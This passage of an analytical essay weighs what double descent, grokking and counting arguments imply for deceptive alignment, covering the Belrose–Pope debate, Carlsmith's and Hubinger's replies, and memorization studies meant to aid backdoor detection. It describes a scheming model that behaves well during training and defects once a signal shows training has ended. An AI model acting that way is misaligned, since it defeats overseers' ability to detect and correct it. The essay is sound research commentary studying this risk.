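The theorem shows that a change of environment can be harmful, not that it always is. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) gives conditions under which overfitting remains benign when the inputs change. Roughly, the weak directions must not vary much more in the new data than in training. In that setting, the correct answer for a given input stays the same. Wald's group studied the harder case, in which the relation between a signal and the answer changes.

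### What this means for deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model misbehaves only once training can no longer modify it, so the concern is how it behaves in rare or new situations. If those situations make up one in a million inputs from the training distribution, the misbehaviour adds at most one in a million to the model's average error rate, and if they never occur in that distribution, it adds nothing. A guarantee of near-optimal average error therefore cannot rule out such a model, whether or not the model also fits noise.

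The failures above do not make deception more likely, either. The models failed because they had memorized wrong labels or relied on a convenient clue, and none of the researchers looked for goals or planning. A model could fit no noise, understand its task perfectly, and still be deceptive.

The rare-group experiments are more relevant to ordinary pseudo-alignment. In the maze with red doors, painting a few doors blue may not be enough, because an overparameterized agent might memorize those few and keep seeking red things everywhere else. If agents behave like the image classifiers that Sagawa's group trained, designers would need about as many blue doors as red ones. This concern applies more to fine-tuning than to pretraining, because pretraining uses far too much text to memorize.

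Alignment writers seem to have made little use of the theorem. A short search in December 2026 found no alignment text that bases an argument on it, though the search was too brief to rule one out. The parody of the counting argument concludes that large networks must overfit, and rejecting that conclusion doesn't require the theorem, only the observation that these networks usually predict well.

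## Good generalization as an argument against scheming

Hubinger took the fact that large networks predict well as evidence of a simplicity prior, and so as a reason to expect inner optimizers. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) used the same fact to argue against expecting scheming, another word for deceptive alignment. They argued that the main reasoning behind fears of scheming would also prove that neural networks cannot generalize. Since networks do generalize, they concluded that the reasoning must be faulty, and put the chance that scheming will arise on its own in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

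### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Their target was Carlsmith's 2023 report, which contains two counting arguments. Both assume that training has produced a capable model that pursues goals, understands its situation and earns high reward. The strict argument uses the word "episode" for the stretch of behaviour that training scores:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
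2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that extends beyond the episode.
3. More of the possible high-reward models are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith did not see how to justify the last step and gave more weight to a "hazy" argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so we should take the possibility of scheming seriously unless we have some further reason to think that training avoids all of these ways. Carlsmith admitted that this argument was "not especially principled". It also concludes less than the strict argument, since a possibility can deserve serious weight without being the most likely outcome.

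### The parody

Belrose and Pope replaced schemers with overfitted networks in the counting argument. In their version, a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalize, so by this reasoning we should expect training to select one that overfits.

They illustrated this with a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function from pairs to sums can assign any of the 19,999 answers to each pair, so there are

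19,999^100,000,000

such functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The training set had 992 problems. Fixing those answers leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions, which is still a number with about 430 million digits.

If we draw one of these at random, each unseen answer has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right. The function will get about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 sums right, or 0.005%. Belrose and Pope found the share of functions that get more than half right too small for standard software to compute, but logarithms give its approximate size. With N unseen problems, there are roughly 2^N ways to choose which half come out right, and each of those N/2 answers has probability 1/19,999:

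log₁₀(share) ≈ N log₁₀ 2 − (N/2) log₁₀ 19,999 ≈ 30 million − 215 million = −185 million

The odds are therefore about 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet Belrose and Pope report that the real network generalized to its test problems.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. The experiment added a term to the training loss that rewarded a network for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks classified almost all their training data correctly but did no better than chance on a third set, not used in training. In one two-class task, they scored below 53% on this test set, while an ordinary network scored 98.5%. The poisoned networks usually had parameters close to those of ordinary ones, so bad solutions exist near the good ones, and ordinary training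 avoids them.

This is strong evidence against a flat prior over functions. It is less reassuring about training that contains even a small incentive to misbehave, because adding one term to the loss was enough to produce networks that failed on new data.

Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues as showing that performance in training predicts test performance well, even when the test data look fairly different from the training data. This doesn't always hold. For example, the 100 copies of BERT scored almost alike on familiar data but very differently on sentences with subject and object swapped.

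### Do wider networks ever do worse?

Wider networks can represent more functions, most of them bad, so the overfitting argument seems to imply that they will generalize worse. Belrose and Pope reply that wider networks "usually generalize better, and never generalize worse". Double descent contradicts the second half of this claim. Near the interpolation threshold, widening ResNet18 raised its test error on noisy data, and widening the translation Transformers raised their test loss even without added noise.

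A footnote limits the claim to networks trained with the maximal update parametrization, or µP, a rule for adjusting the initial weights and the learning rate to a network's width. The adjustment matters because each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The optimizer Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, and these changes often push the sum in the same direction. With inputs of about 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, one step can move the sum by about 0.01 in a unit with 100 inputs, but by about 1 in a unit with 10,000. A learning rate that suits the narrow network may be far too high for the wide one. For layers made of such units, µP divides the rate by 100 when the width grows by a factor of 100, so one step has a similar effect in both networks.

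Nakkiran's group used the same learning rate at every width in its main ResNet18 experiment, so µP might have changed the curve somewhat. But µP probably would not remove the peak in general. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero reaches the same minimum-norm solution with any learning rate small enough to converge, so rescaling the rate does not change the peak. The footnote does not establish whether µP removes the peak in deep networks that fit noisy labels, which would have to be tested experimentally.

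The parody works without the stronger claim. If training chose at random among exact fits to the training data, test error would stay near chance however wide the network became. The second descent is therefore good evidence for Belrose and Pope's main point, even though the peak in test error before it contradicts their wording.

### What makes outcomes equally likely?

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes unless there is a reason to favour some of them. This works for dice because manufacturers design them to land on each side equally often. In other cases, the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

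A LessWrong post from May 2026 about counting arguments in AI safety uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we pick the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, it is 1/2. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. Each method treats different things as equally likely, so the question has no single answer until we specify how to draw the chord.

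By analogy, the share of possible AI systems with harmful goals depends on whether we count goals, programs or network weights. The post's author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers train these systems.

A commenter replied that friendly goals take up a small share of almost any space we might choose. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The commenter then proposed a specific space, all possible weight settings of an enormous network built like GPT-2. The author considered this a more reasonable starting point but doubted that it revealed much about the result of training. As an analogy, the author noted that very few of the possible genomes for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The analogy shows that selection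 can produce outcomes that are very rare among the possibilities, but not that training selects for friendly goals as reliably as evolution selected for legs.

The philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict the principle of indifference to the most basic variables in an explanation. If a model's goals explain its behaviour, this rule might let us count goals but not behaviours, which would save the original argument but not the parody. Belrose and Pope instead regard a goal as a convenient description of patterns in behaviour, and doubt that training produces a general planning engine with a separate slot for a goal.

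Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit internal objective may not lead to scheming. Suppose a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans, estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit from each with a classifier, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Like an inner optimizer, this system searches for plans that score well on an internal objective. Given more plans to search, Belrose and Pope expect it to find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but not a plan to blackmail the hospital's management.

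Carlsmith replied that explicit goals help explain what people do, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. If models become that goal-directed, the concern about scheming applies whichever philosophical account of goals is right. The hospital example also depends on a classifier that learned only from past medical plans. A model trained to carry out long and varied projects could have a much broader representation of its objective.

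### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions. He argued that a counting argument should instead count the ways to implement each function, such as programs or settings of a network's parameters, because some functions have vastly more implementations than others.

Hubinger explained this with data points that lie on a straight line. Many programs compute the line, because we can add any amount of irrelevant code to the shortest one without changing its output. It is therefore wrong to say that there is only one way to learn the line but many ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

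Suppose every program is 100 bits long and ignores the bits it doesn't need. A program for the line needs 20 particular bits, so the other 80 can take any values, and 2⁸⁰ programs compute the line. A program that memorizes the points needs 50 particular bits, and 10 more determine what it does elsewhere. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memorizing functions with 2⁴⁰ programs each, or 2⁵⁰ programs in all. Counting functions predicts overfitting, because the memorizing functions outnumber the line 1,024 to one. But counting programs predicts generalization, because the line has about a billion times as many programs as all the memorizing functions combined.

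*Neural Redshift* (2024) supports the general idea. It finds that networks with random weights favour functions of a particular complexity before any training. The architecture determines that level, which isn't always low. Networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero, favour low complexity, which often suits real problems. However, one of the paper's measures of complexity is how rapidly a function's output varies, which differs from description length. The finding helps explain why the parody's conclusion is false, but it does not show how many parameter settings produce schemers.

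Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought Hubinger's reply conceded the point. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), which grew out of a draft of Belrose and Pope's post, Turner noted that Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid and that researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to count there effectively. Turner concluded that until someone presents a valid count, the argument provides almost no evidence that pretraining and light fine-tuning on human feedback will produce schemers. Turner's conclusion does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously.

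A commenter under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* answered that Hubinger and others associated with counting arguments had never meant to count functions. Turner doubted this because Hubinger's 2022 talk had claimed that there is essentially only one internally aligned model. That claim can't be true of parameter settings, since many settings compute the same function. For example, ten hidden units in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, in 10! = 3,628,800 ways without changing any output. Hubinger replied that the talk gave only a high-level version of the argument.

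Belrose raised a related objection, that a proper count of parameter settings would weight them by the probabilities with which developers choose a network's initial weights. An argument based on that weighting would no longer depend on the principle of indifference, so Belrose would not call it a counting argument. Hubinger welcomed such priors, including one that describes very wide networks with random weights, but said it was hard to connect them to a high-level property like deception. Belrose challenged Hubinger to produce the calculation, but none appeared in the exchange.

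Hubinger showed that the parody does not refute every counting argument, but Turner and Belrose showed that nobody had done the relevant count. Hubinger himself thought that no airtight mathematical argument shows deception is likely, and that experiments were a more promising way to settle the question.

Two comments on Belrose and Pope's post, dated 29 February and 4 March 2024, link to Hubinger's 2019 follow-up on double descent. One is probably Hubinger's answer to a reader who asked why networks with more parameters generalize better if training favours simplicity. Hubinger said that a larger network can run algorithms that need more computation, so a speed prior has less influence and a simplicity prior has more. Hubinger also inferred greater simplicity from better generalization, as in 2019. The other is probably Hubinger's reply to Belrose, which cited earlier posts as proof of having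 studied real networks.

The first answer matters more here because it uses the success of large networks to defend the corrected counting argument. It has the same weakness as the 2019 version.

### Counting and simplicity

Zack Davis, reviewing Belrose and Pope's post on LessWrong, disliked its treatment of indifference and goals but thought the parody made an important and neglected point. Davis couldn't see how a corrected count would favour schemers, because simpler goals should be more likely than a random choice among many goals.

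Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. The counting version is that there are many possible goals, and "helpfulness" is only one of them. The simplicity version is that "the goal is", with the rest left blank, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program reads its goal from whatever bits happen to follow, leaving the goal unspecified is simple and also allows many different goals.

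The 100-bit programs show why the two descriptions agree. Suppose any capable planner needs 50 bits, the designers' goal needs another 30, and the reasoning for deception needs 10.

| Program | Bits that must be right | Free bits | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned planner | 50 + 30 = 80 | 20 | 2²⁰ |
| Deceptive planner with any long-term goal | 50 + 10 = 60 | 40 | 2⁴⁰ |

Deceptive programs outnumber aligned ones by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million to one. The same ratio follows from the deceptive specification being 20 bits shorter. But if the reasoning for deception takes 40 bits instead of 10, there are only 2¹⁰ deceptive programs, and aligned programs outnumber them by about 1,000 to one.

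So Byrnes is right that a proper count need not predict overfitting. But the equivalence also means counting adds no evidence beyond the simplicity argument. The conclusion depends on whether deception takes more bits to specify than the designers' goal and on how closely training resembles a prior over programs, and both are unknown.

After this reply, Davis lowered the review's score from +9 to +1 and explained that they had assumed neural networks are closer to a speed prior. Byrnes agreed that speed counts against deception, because a deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, but thought the effect might be tiny.

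In a later exchange, Davis asked what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted by simplicity. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be very confident that its chance of heads is between 0.55 and 0.65. The number of wrong answers matters little if the evidence makes most of them improbable. The other participant replied that under any reasonable weighting, the possible models that generalize badly still far outweigh those that generalize as people want.

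Davis's best counterexample comes from a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in only about 2% of training episodes was enough for the agent to learn to seek it, although it could in principle have learned countless rules that fit those episodes but failed elsewhere. This result is more encouraging than the rare-group experiments with birds and celebrity photographs, where large networks memorized the exceptions. One possible reason is that exceptions are harder to memorize for an agent playing many varied levels than for a classifier that sees the same photographs repeatedly.

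Byrnes accepted that the game supports ordinary generalization but denied that it tests scheming. The game agent could not have understood its training and played along for the sake of another goal, so it could only have learned goals that directly produced good play. In a model capable of scheming, almost any long-term goal could produce good behaviour in training. Byrnes added that if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, the counting argument provides negligible evidence of danger.

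### How much should overfitting's absence change the estimate?

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but denied that it justified a low probability of scheming. Giving overfitting substantial weight may have been reasonable before anyone had seen how neural networks behave, even though the prediction turned out to be wrong.

Carlsmith compared training to a man named Bob choosing a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, we would give substantial weight to a Chinese restaurant. Now suppose we learn that Bob also had a choice of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room for an afternoon out, and went golfing. Counting the options would have led us to expect a cinema, but that mistake tells us little about where Bob ate.

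This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one failed count makes every count worthless, but it may understate how much researchers have learned from seeing which solutions training finds in a huge number of tasks. If Bob repeatedly ignored the most common option in other cities, we should expect him to have definite preferences, though we still couldn't say whether they favour Chinese food.

Another commenter objected that networks generalize today partly because researchers spent years finding ways to prevent overfitting, while nobody has yet found equivalent methods for preventing scheming. The objection has some merit, but ordinary networks lose only a little accuracy without the usual regularizers, so deliberate precautions explain only part of why they generalize.

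A similar objection applies to Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning favours the kind of generalization people want, which they support by arguing that it would otherwise have no economic value. Developers collect more data and change their methods until a system behaves well, and they discard many systems that don't. This selection explains part of why networks seem to do what people want. But developers can select only for what they can measure, and a deceptive model might look good on every measure.

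### Where the analogy fails

In the addition task, only one function gives the right answer to all 100 million problems. A network might compute it because it has learned to add, or because correct answers serve a goal it will pursue later. Belrose and Pope's count does not distinguish these two networks, since their outputs match on every problem it includes. Testing on new problems of the same kind reveals an overfitted network, which gets them wrong, but a deceptive network would answer them correctly.

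The aligned and deceptive networks can behave differently only if the inputs include some sign that training has ended. Suppose each problem comes with a marker that is 0 throughout training and testing, and 1 afterwards. This doubles the number of possible inputs to 200 million. Of all the functions that add correctly when the marker is 0, only one also adds correctly on every problem when it is 1. Ordinary test results cannot show which of these functions the network has learned.

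A simple network gives some reason for optimism. While the marker is always 0, the weights attached to it don't affect the output, so nothing in the data trains the network to treat the marker as a signal. Those weights may keep their random starting values and cause some errors when the marker changes to 1, but the errors would be accidental. A schemer would have to recognize the marker and know what it meant. The counting arguments for scheming start from models that can already do this, so the simple network's behaviour is little evidence about those models.

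To see how test results should change our beliefs, suppose we consider a network 50% likely to be overfitted, 40% likely to be aligned and 10% likely to be deceptive before testing it, and that it then does well on ordinary test data.

| Kind of network | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned | 40% | 100% | 80% |
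| Deceptive | 10% | 100% | 20% |

The result rules out overfitting but leaves the odds of aligned to deceptive at 4 to 1. The probability of deception doubles because the probability previously assigned to overfitting is redistributed among the remaining hypotheses.

Good generalization could still count against scheming indirectly, if it shows that training favours some property that aligned models have and schemers lack. Carlsmith asked what training might favour. Behaving alike on training and test data doesn't distinguish the two, since a schemer does that too. Simplicity might, but Hubinger argues that it favours schemers.

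Belrose and Pope suggest more specific reasons why training might not produce schemers. They describe modern networks as collections of shallower networks, in which the chains of reasoning needed for scheming would be hard to implement. This is less persuasive for models that write out their reasoning. They also point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. But language models already respond sharply to small changes in wording, such as an added "not" that reverses the correct answer. The tendency toward gradual change may make scheming less likely, but nobody has measured by how much.

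The parody therefore refutes the strict argument, which Carlsmith had not endorsed, but it does not justify putting the probability of scheming as low as 0.1%. An estimate that low would need direct evidence that training disfavours schemers, which the success of ordinary networks on ordinary test data does not provide.

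## What the results changed in alignment research and risk estimates

Researchers can also gather evidence about what training favours by examining what a network stores as it moves from memorizing its data to generalizing. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a network small enough to draw, though they were not testing Hubinger's argument. They worked in interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. Researchers in that field had mostly succeeded with the parts of networks that carry out clean, general procedures, and had explained little about what overfitting looks like inside a network.

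### Storing examples and storing features

An earlier Anthropic paper had shown that small networks can represent more features, or properties of the input, than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions. This arrangement, called superposition, works because most features are absent most of the time and so seldom interfere with each other. A single training example, treated as a feature, is as rare as a feature can be, so Henighan's group suspected that networks might also memorize examples in superposition.

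Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. Each number had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being nonzero, so an input had about ten active features, and the group scaled every input to length 1. The network had to squeeze the input x into two numbers, h, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The group trained copies of this network on datasets of different sizes.

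With few training examples, the features looked randomly scattered when plotted, but the hidden vectors (h) of the training examples formed a regular polygon, with one example at each corner.

An example with five inputs shows why a polygon works. Suppose the inputs have no active features in common, and the network puts them at the corners of a pentagon, at distance r from the centre. Given the first input, Wᵀh is a mixture of all five, each weighted by r² times the cosine of the angle between its corner and the first one. The nearest corners are 72° away, so if r² is 1.45, the first input has weight 1.45, its two neighbours have 0.45, and the other two have negative weights. An offset that subtracts 0.45 of every input then leaves the first with weight 1, and ReLU removes the rest. With 100 inputs, the nearest corners are only 3.6° away and r² has to be about 507, so memorizing more inputs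 this way requires increasingly large weights.

With large datasets, the result reversed. Five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network mostly ignored the others. At sizes in between, neither plot showed a clear shape. Loss on new data, averaged over four random datasets of each size, rose in this middle range and then fell. The group saw the same rise and fall when it also varied the number of hidden units.

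The labels in these experiments had no errors, because the network only had to copy its input. The unavoidable error came from compressing 10,000 features into two numbers. This fits the finding by Schaeffer's group that a pattern too complicated for the model can have the same effect as label noise.

Generalizing lowered the loss very little. A network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1, because every input has length 1. Perfectly reproducing five of the 10,000 features would lower that to about 0.9995. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, put the original peak in loss at about 1.01. Jermyn found the same three regimes but a peak as high as 5,000, and neither Jermyn nor the original group could explain the difference.

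Jermyn also found that stronger weight decay did not make the network switch to features earlier, which counts against the idea that weight decay causes the switch by ruling out the large weights that memorizing needs. The switch came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training data, whether the features were common or rare, although this rule was less exact for networks with more hidden units. The network therefore seems to have learned the general features because the data contained enough examples of them, whereas Hubinger had attributed generalization to a wider choice of exact fits.

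The experiment also complicates the idea that the simpler solution is the one that generalizes. In the comments on the LessWrong summary *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, one reader pointed out that when there are fewer examples than features, treating each example as a feature explains the data just as well with fewer parts. The memorizing network is the simpler one by that count. A co-author of the paper replied that only the networks that stored features did better than chance on new data, but accepted that a different source of data could have produced the same few examples and favored the memorizing solution.

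### What this offered interpretability

The same author explained in the comments that the result mattered because overfitting might have been too messy for anyone to understand. That would be a serious problem for language models, because people want them to memorize some texts, such as the Bible or the US constitution. In the toy network, overfitting looked messy when the researchers plotted features but orderly when they plotted examples. The author called the double descent "really just the cherry on the cake".

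The author also hoped the results would help with anomaly detection, which here means noticing when a model produces an answer by an unusual internal route. Jermyn had trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network represented that example at one corner of its pentagon and used the other four for ordinary features. A model with a hidden backdoor, a harmful response that only a rare trigger sets off, might look similar, with one special case stored among many general mechanisms. The author argued that researchers would have to disentangle superposition to tell the special case from an unusual mixture of ordinary features.

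A researcher who worked on anomaly detection doubted this, because a detector might only need to register that something atypical had happened, without identifying which direction in the network was responsible. The two were comparing research plans, and a memorized example in a two-unit network is very different from a model that conceals a goal. Still, this approach connects double descent to safety more directly than the 2019 argument did, because it gives researchers something to look for inside a model.

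Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, followed up this work in *More findings on memorization and double descent* (2023), with mentorship from Hubinger, Jermyn and others. He hoped that understanding memorization would make backdoors easier to detect. When he used a tenth as many features, each ten times as likely to be active, the double descent peak came at a tenth of the dataset size, as Jermyn's rule predicts. He also found double descent in a standard two-layer network and in one modelled on the last step of a language model, where the model turns its internal state into a choice of word.

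In that last setting, Hobbhahn worked out by hand how one network had memorized 500 examples. The network classified all of them correctly but got every new example wrong. Hobbhahn admitted that the exercise gave little general insight and taught little about transformers. A companion post, *More findings on maximal data dimension*, studied a measure that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had suggested for how far a network has memorized a particular example.

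Hobbhahn came to expect double descent in many settings, based on results from a family of toy networks trained for a long time on small artificial datasets.

### Grokking and double descent

Hubinger's 2022 argument that training favors simple solutions cited grokking, in which a model memorizes its training data and only later in training learns to solve new problems. Davies, Langosco and Krueger proposed in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) that grokking and double descent are the same process. If they are, evidence about one is evidence about the other.

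They described a network as a collection of patterns that it learns at different speeds. It first learns a heuristic that generalizes well but covers only some cases, then a memorizing pattern that fits all the training data but generalizes badly. The pattern it learns last generalizes well, and the network's inductive bias favors it once it is available. In the invented example below, the heuristic and the slow pattern always carry over to new cases, and the memorizing pattern never does. Where the heuristic and the memorizing pattern both fit, each determines the network's output on half of the new cases. Wherever the slow pattern works, it determines the output.

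| Stage | Heuristic fits | Memorizing pattern fits | Slow pattern fits | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent, early | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Double descent, middle | 60% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Double descent, late | 60% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 86% |
| Grokking, early | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Grokking, middle | 2% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| Grokking, late | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

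The two cases differ only in how much the heuristic and the slow pattern can cover. But the model's ability to reproduce both curves is unsurprising, because whoever sets it up chooses the speeds and which patterns generalize.

Davies and colleagues put the idea to a better test by using it to make a new prediction. Double descent occurs as networks grow as well as during training, so they predicted that grokking would too. They trained small transformers of different widths to divide numbers modulo 97. As width increased, test loss fell, rose steeply around the size at which the networks fitted their training data, and fell again. They also found that the networks learned a quick heuristic early in training, that zero divided by anything is zero. This briefly lifted test accuracy above chance before memorization pushed it down.

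Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, gave a more specific account. They built on earlier work in which a memorizing circuit and a general one compete inside the network. Weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, but the general circuit does not, so beyond some critical amount of data weight decay favours the general circuit.

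Huang's group trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Wider networks needed less data to grok. A network of width 64 reached nearly perfect accuracy on new problems with 3,000 training examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. Wider networks could also memorize more. The group predicted from these two trends that double descent would occur when data are scarce. The narrowest networks can't memorize everything, so they learn some of the rule. Somewhat wider ones memorize everything and stop there. The widest also memorize, but then switch to the rule. Experiments with smaller datasets showed this sequence, and a harder task, squaring the sum, deepened the dip in accuracy at intermediate widths when networks were trained on 3,000 examples.

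Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what Hubinger described in 2019, where a simpler fit replaces a more complex one after training error reaches zero. The network replaces one exact fit to the training data with another that generalizes better. However, the pressure toward the simpler fit comes from explicit weight decay, which Nakkiran's main image experiment did not use, and "simpler" here means having smaller weights.

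*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) connects the two phenomena by extending the effective number of parameters, a measure Curth's group had used for trees and linear regression, to neural networks. It computes the measure separately for training and test inputs, and the two values diverge both in double descent on CIFAR-10 and in grokking. For new images, larger networks do not necessarily compute more complicated functions. This adds support in deep networks for the weaker part of Hubinger's premise, that more parameters need not mean more complexity. Like Curth's version, however, the measure does not track description length.

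Later comparisons found differences between grokking and double descent. *Two Speeds of Learning* analyzes a network's last layer separately from the earlier layers, which turn an input into an internal representation. In grokking on three mathematical tasks, the last layer fitted the training examples first. The representation improved gradually, and a substantial part of that improvement came before test accuracy jumped. In double descent with label noise, the representation got worse while test accuracy fell, and during the recovery the wrong labels increasingly drove changes to the last layer. A new last layer trained on the same representation did better than the network's own.

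Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, also distinguish grokking from double descent, which they class as a mathematically different kind of transition. They fixed the overall size of a network's weights during training and found that the network grokked at every size they tried within a moderate range, but took longer to do so when the weights were larger. By their formula, raising the size by a tenth of its usual value at grokking roughly doubles the delay. Their comparison uses double descent in a linear model, though, so it is weak evidence about deep networks with noisy labels.

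The single-process account therefore works best for modular arithmetic, where an exact rule exists and the labels are clean. *To Grok Grokking* (2026), which proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, still describes the account as a hypothesis, and *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) calls for a new mechanism to explain the noisy case. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that grokking appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets, that it fades as the data grow, and that attempts to produce it in realistic settings have failed. The fact that a network settles on an exact algorithm for modular division is poor evidence that a language model will settle on the simplest goal.

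Davies and colleagues hoped that a better theory of generalization could one day let developers predict that a system trained for its operator's short-term approval would start deceiving the operator once it was able to. They made no such prediction themselves, and they worried that the same theory might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

### When the simpler solution fits worse

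The 2019 argument used simplicity only to choose between models that fit the training data equally well. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that a simpler model can be preferred even when it fits the data worse. They rely on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function.

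The theory compares regions of parameter space. Suppose one region contains a simple, misaligned solution and another a complex, aligned one, and that the aligned solution fits the data better. With n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is

Δλ · log n − n · Δℓ

Here Δℓ is how much worse the simple solution fits each example on average. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity and is low where the loss has a broad, flat basin. The difference Δλ is how much lower λ is for the simple solution.

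For an invented case with Δλ = 10 and Δℓ = 0.01, the natural logarithm gives:

| Training examples | Advantage from simplicity | Penalty for worse fit | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 10 | Simple |
| 9,100 | 91 | 91 | About even |
| 100,000 | 115 | 1,000 | Complex |

A model may learn a shortcut even from a training set that describes the intended behaviour perfectly, if that set is too small. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine developers who specify good behaviour in thousands of pages of rules and examples. A heuristic that satisfies most of these rules and examples could be much simpler than the values behind them.

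This argument needs neither zero training error nor more parameters than the data require, so Shah's objection that powerful systems would have too much data to fit exactly does not apply. But it restores much of the belief that Hubinger set out to refute, because when one solution fits better, enough data will eventually outweigh any fixed advantage in simplicity.

That remedy fails for deceptive alignment. If the deceptive and the aligned model behave identically in training, Δℓ is zero and only the simplicity term remains. That term grows with the data, from 69 to 115 in the example, because each new data point narrows the range of parameters that fit well, and narrows it faster around the complex solution. The odds between two perfectly fitting hypotheses, by contrast, stay fixed. If the deceptive solution has the lower λ, the formula would strengthen Hubinger's claim that inductive biases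 persist. Nobody has measured whether it does, and the extra reasoning that deception requires could make its λ higher.

The theory also describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. As evidence that the theory carries over to gradient descent, the group cites work by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learn to do linear regression from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with low estimated complexity, then moved to a more complex one that memorized. In grokking and in Hubinger's "prior descent", the simpler solution arrives last. Whether more training makes a network simpler therefore appears to depend on the task.

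*You Are What You Eat* mentions double descent only once, as a reason for hope. It suggests that larger models might be easier to interpret, because extra capacity could let them converge on simpler structure that different models share, "as in double descent". In 2019 Hubinger had treated the same supposed tendency toward simpler structure as a danger. The original experiments don't directly support either use.

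### What people said they changed

Shah accepted double descent in 2019, but that did not settle his view of the safety argument. In a January 2021 comment on Hubinger's summary, he recalled being uncertain about the arguments in both of Hubinger's posts when they came out. He added that his opinion of whether any underlying claim was true "seemed nearly independent of my beliefs in double descent". On this view, learning that the curve was universal, or that it was an artefact, would barely change someone's reasons for expecting or doubting inner optimizers.

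Others gave the result more weight. One reader called it strong evidence that stochastic gradient descent has something like a simplicity prior, which might encourage deceptive alignment, but was cautiously optimistic that new training methods could avoid this. Another thought it very important that bigger models can be simpler. The reader whose estimate of when advanced AI will arrive had changed "to a noticeable degree" did not say in which direction or by how much.

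In 2019, Hubinger took the result as evidence for a speed prior in real training, but by 2022 he was using it to argue against relying on one. His conclusions changed less, and he considered deceptive alignment a serious concern throughout, even after he narrowed the claim that larger models are simpler.

None of these people raised or lowered a stated probability of inner optimizers or deceptive alignment because of double descent, and no such change has turned up elsewhere in the alignment literature. Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% or less rests on the broader observation that neural networks generalize, not on double descent.

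The results had little visible effect on research priorities. Hubinger used the 2019 results to urge more work on inductive biases, which he already considered important. Hobbhahn spent part of a training programme for alignment researchers on memorization and double descent. Anthropic's study came out of its existing work on superposition, and Anthropic would have had reason to study memorization even if the loss curve had shown no double descent.

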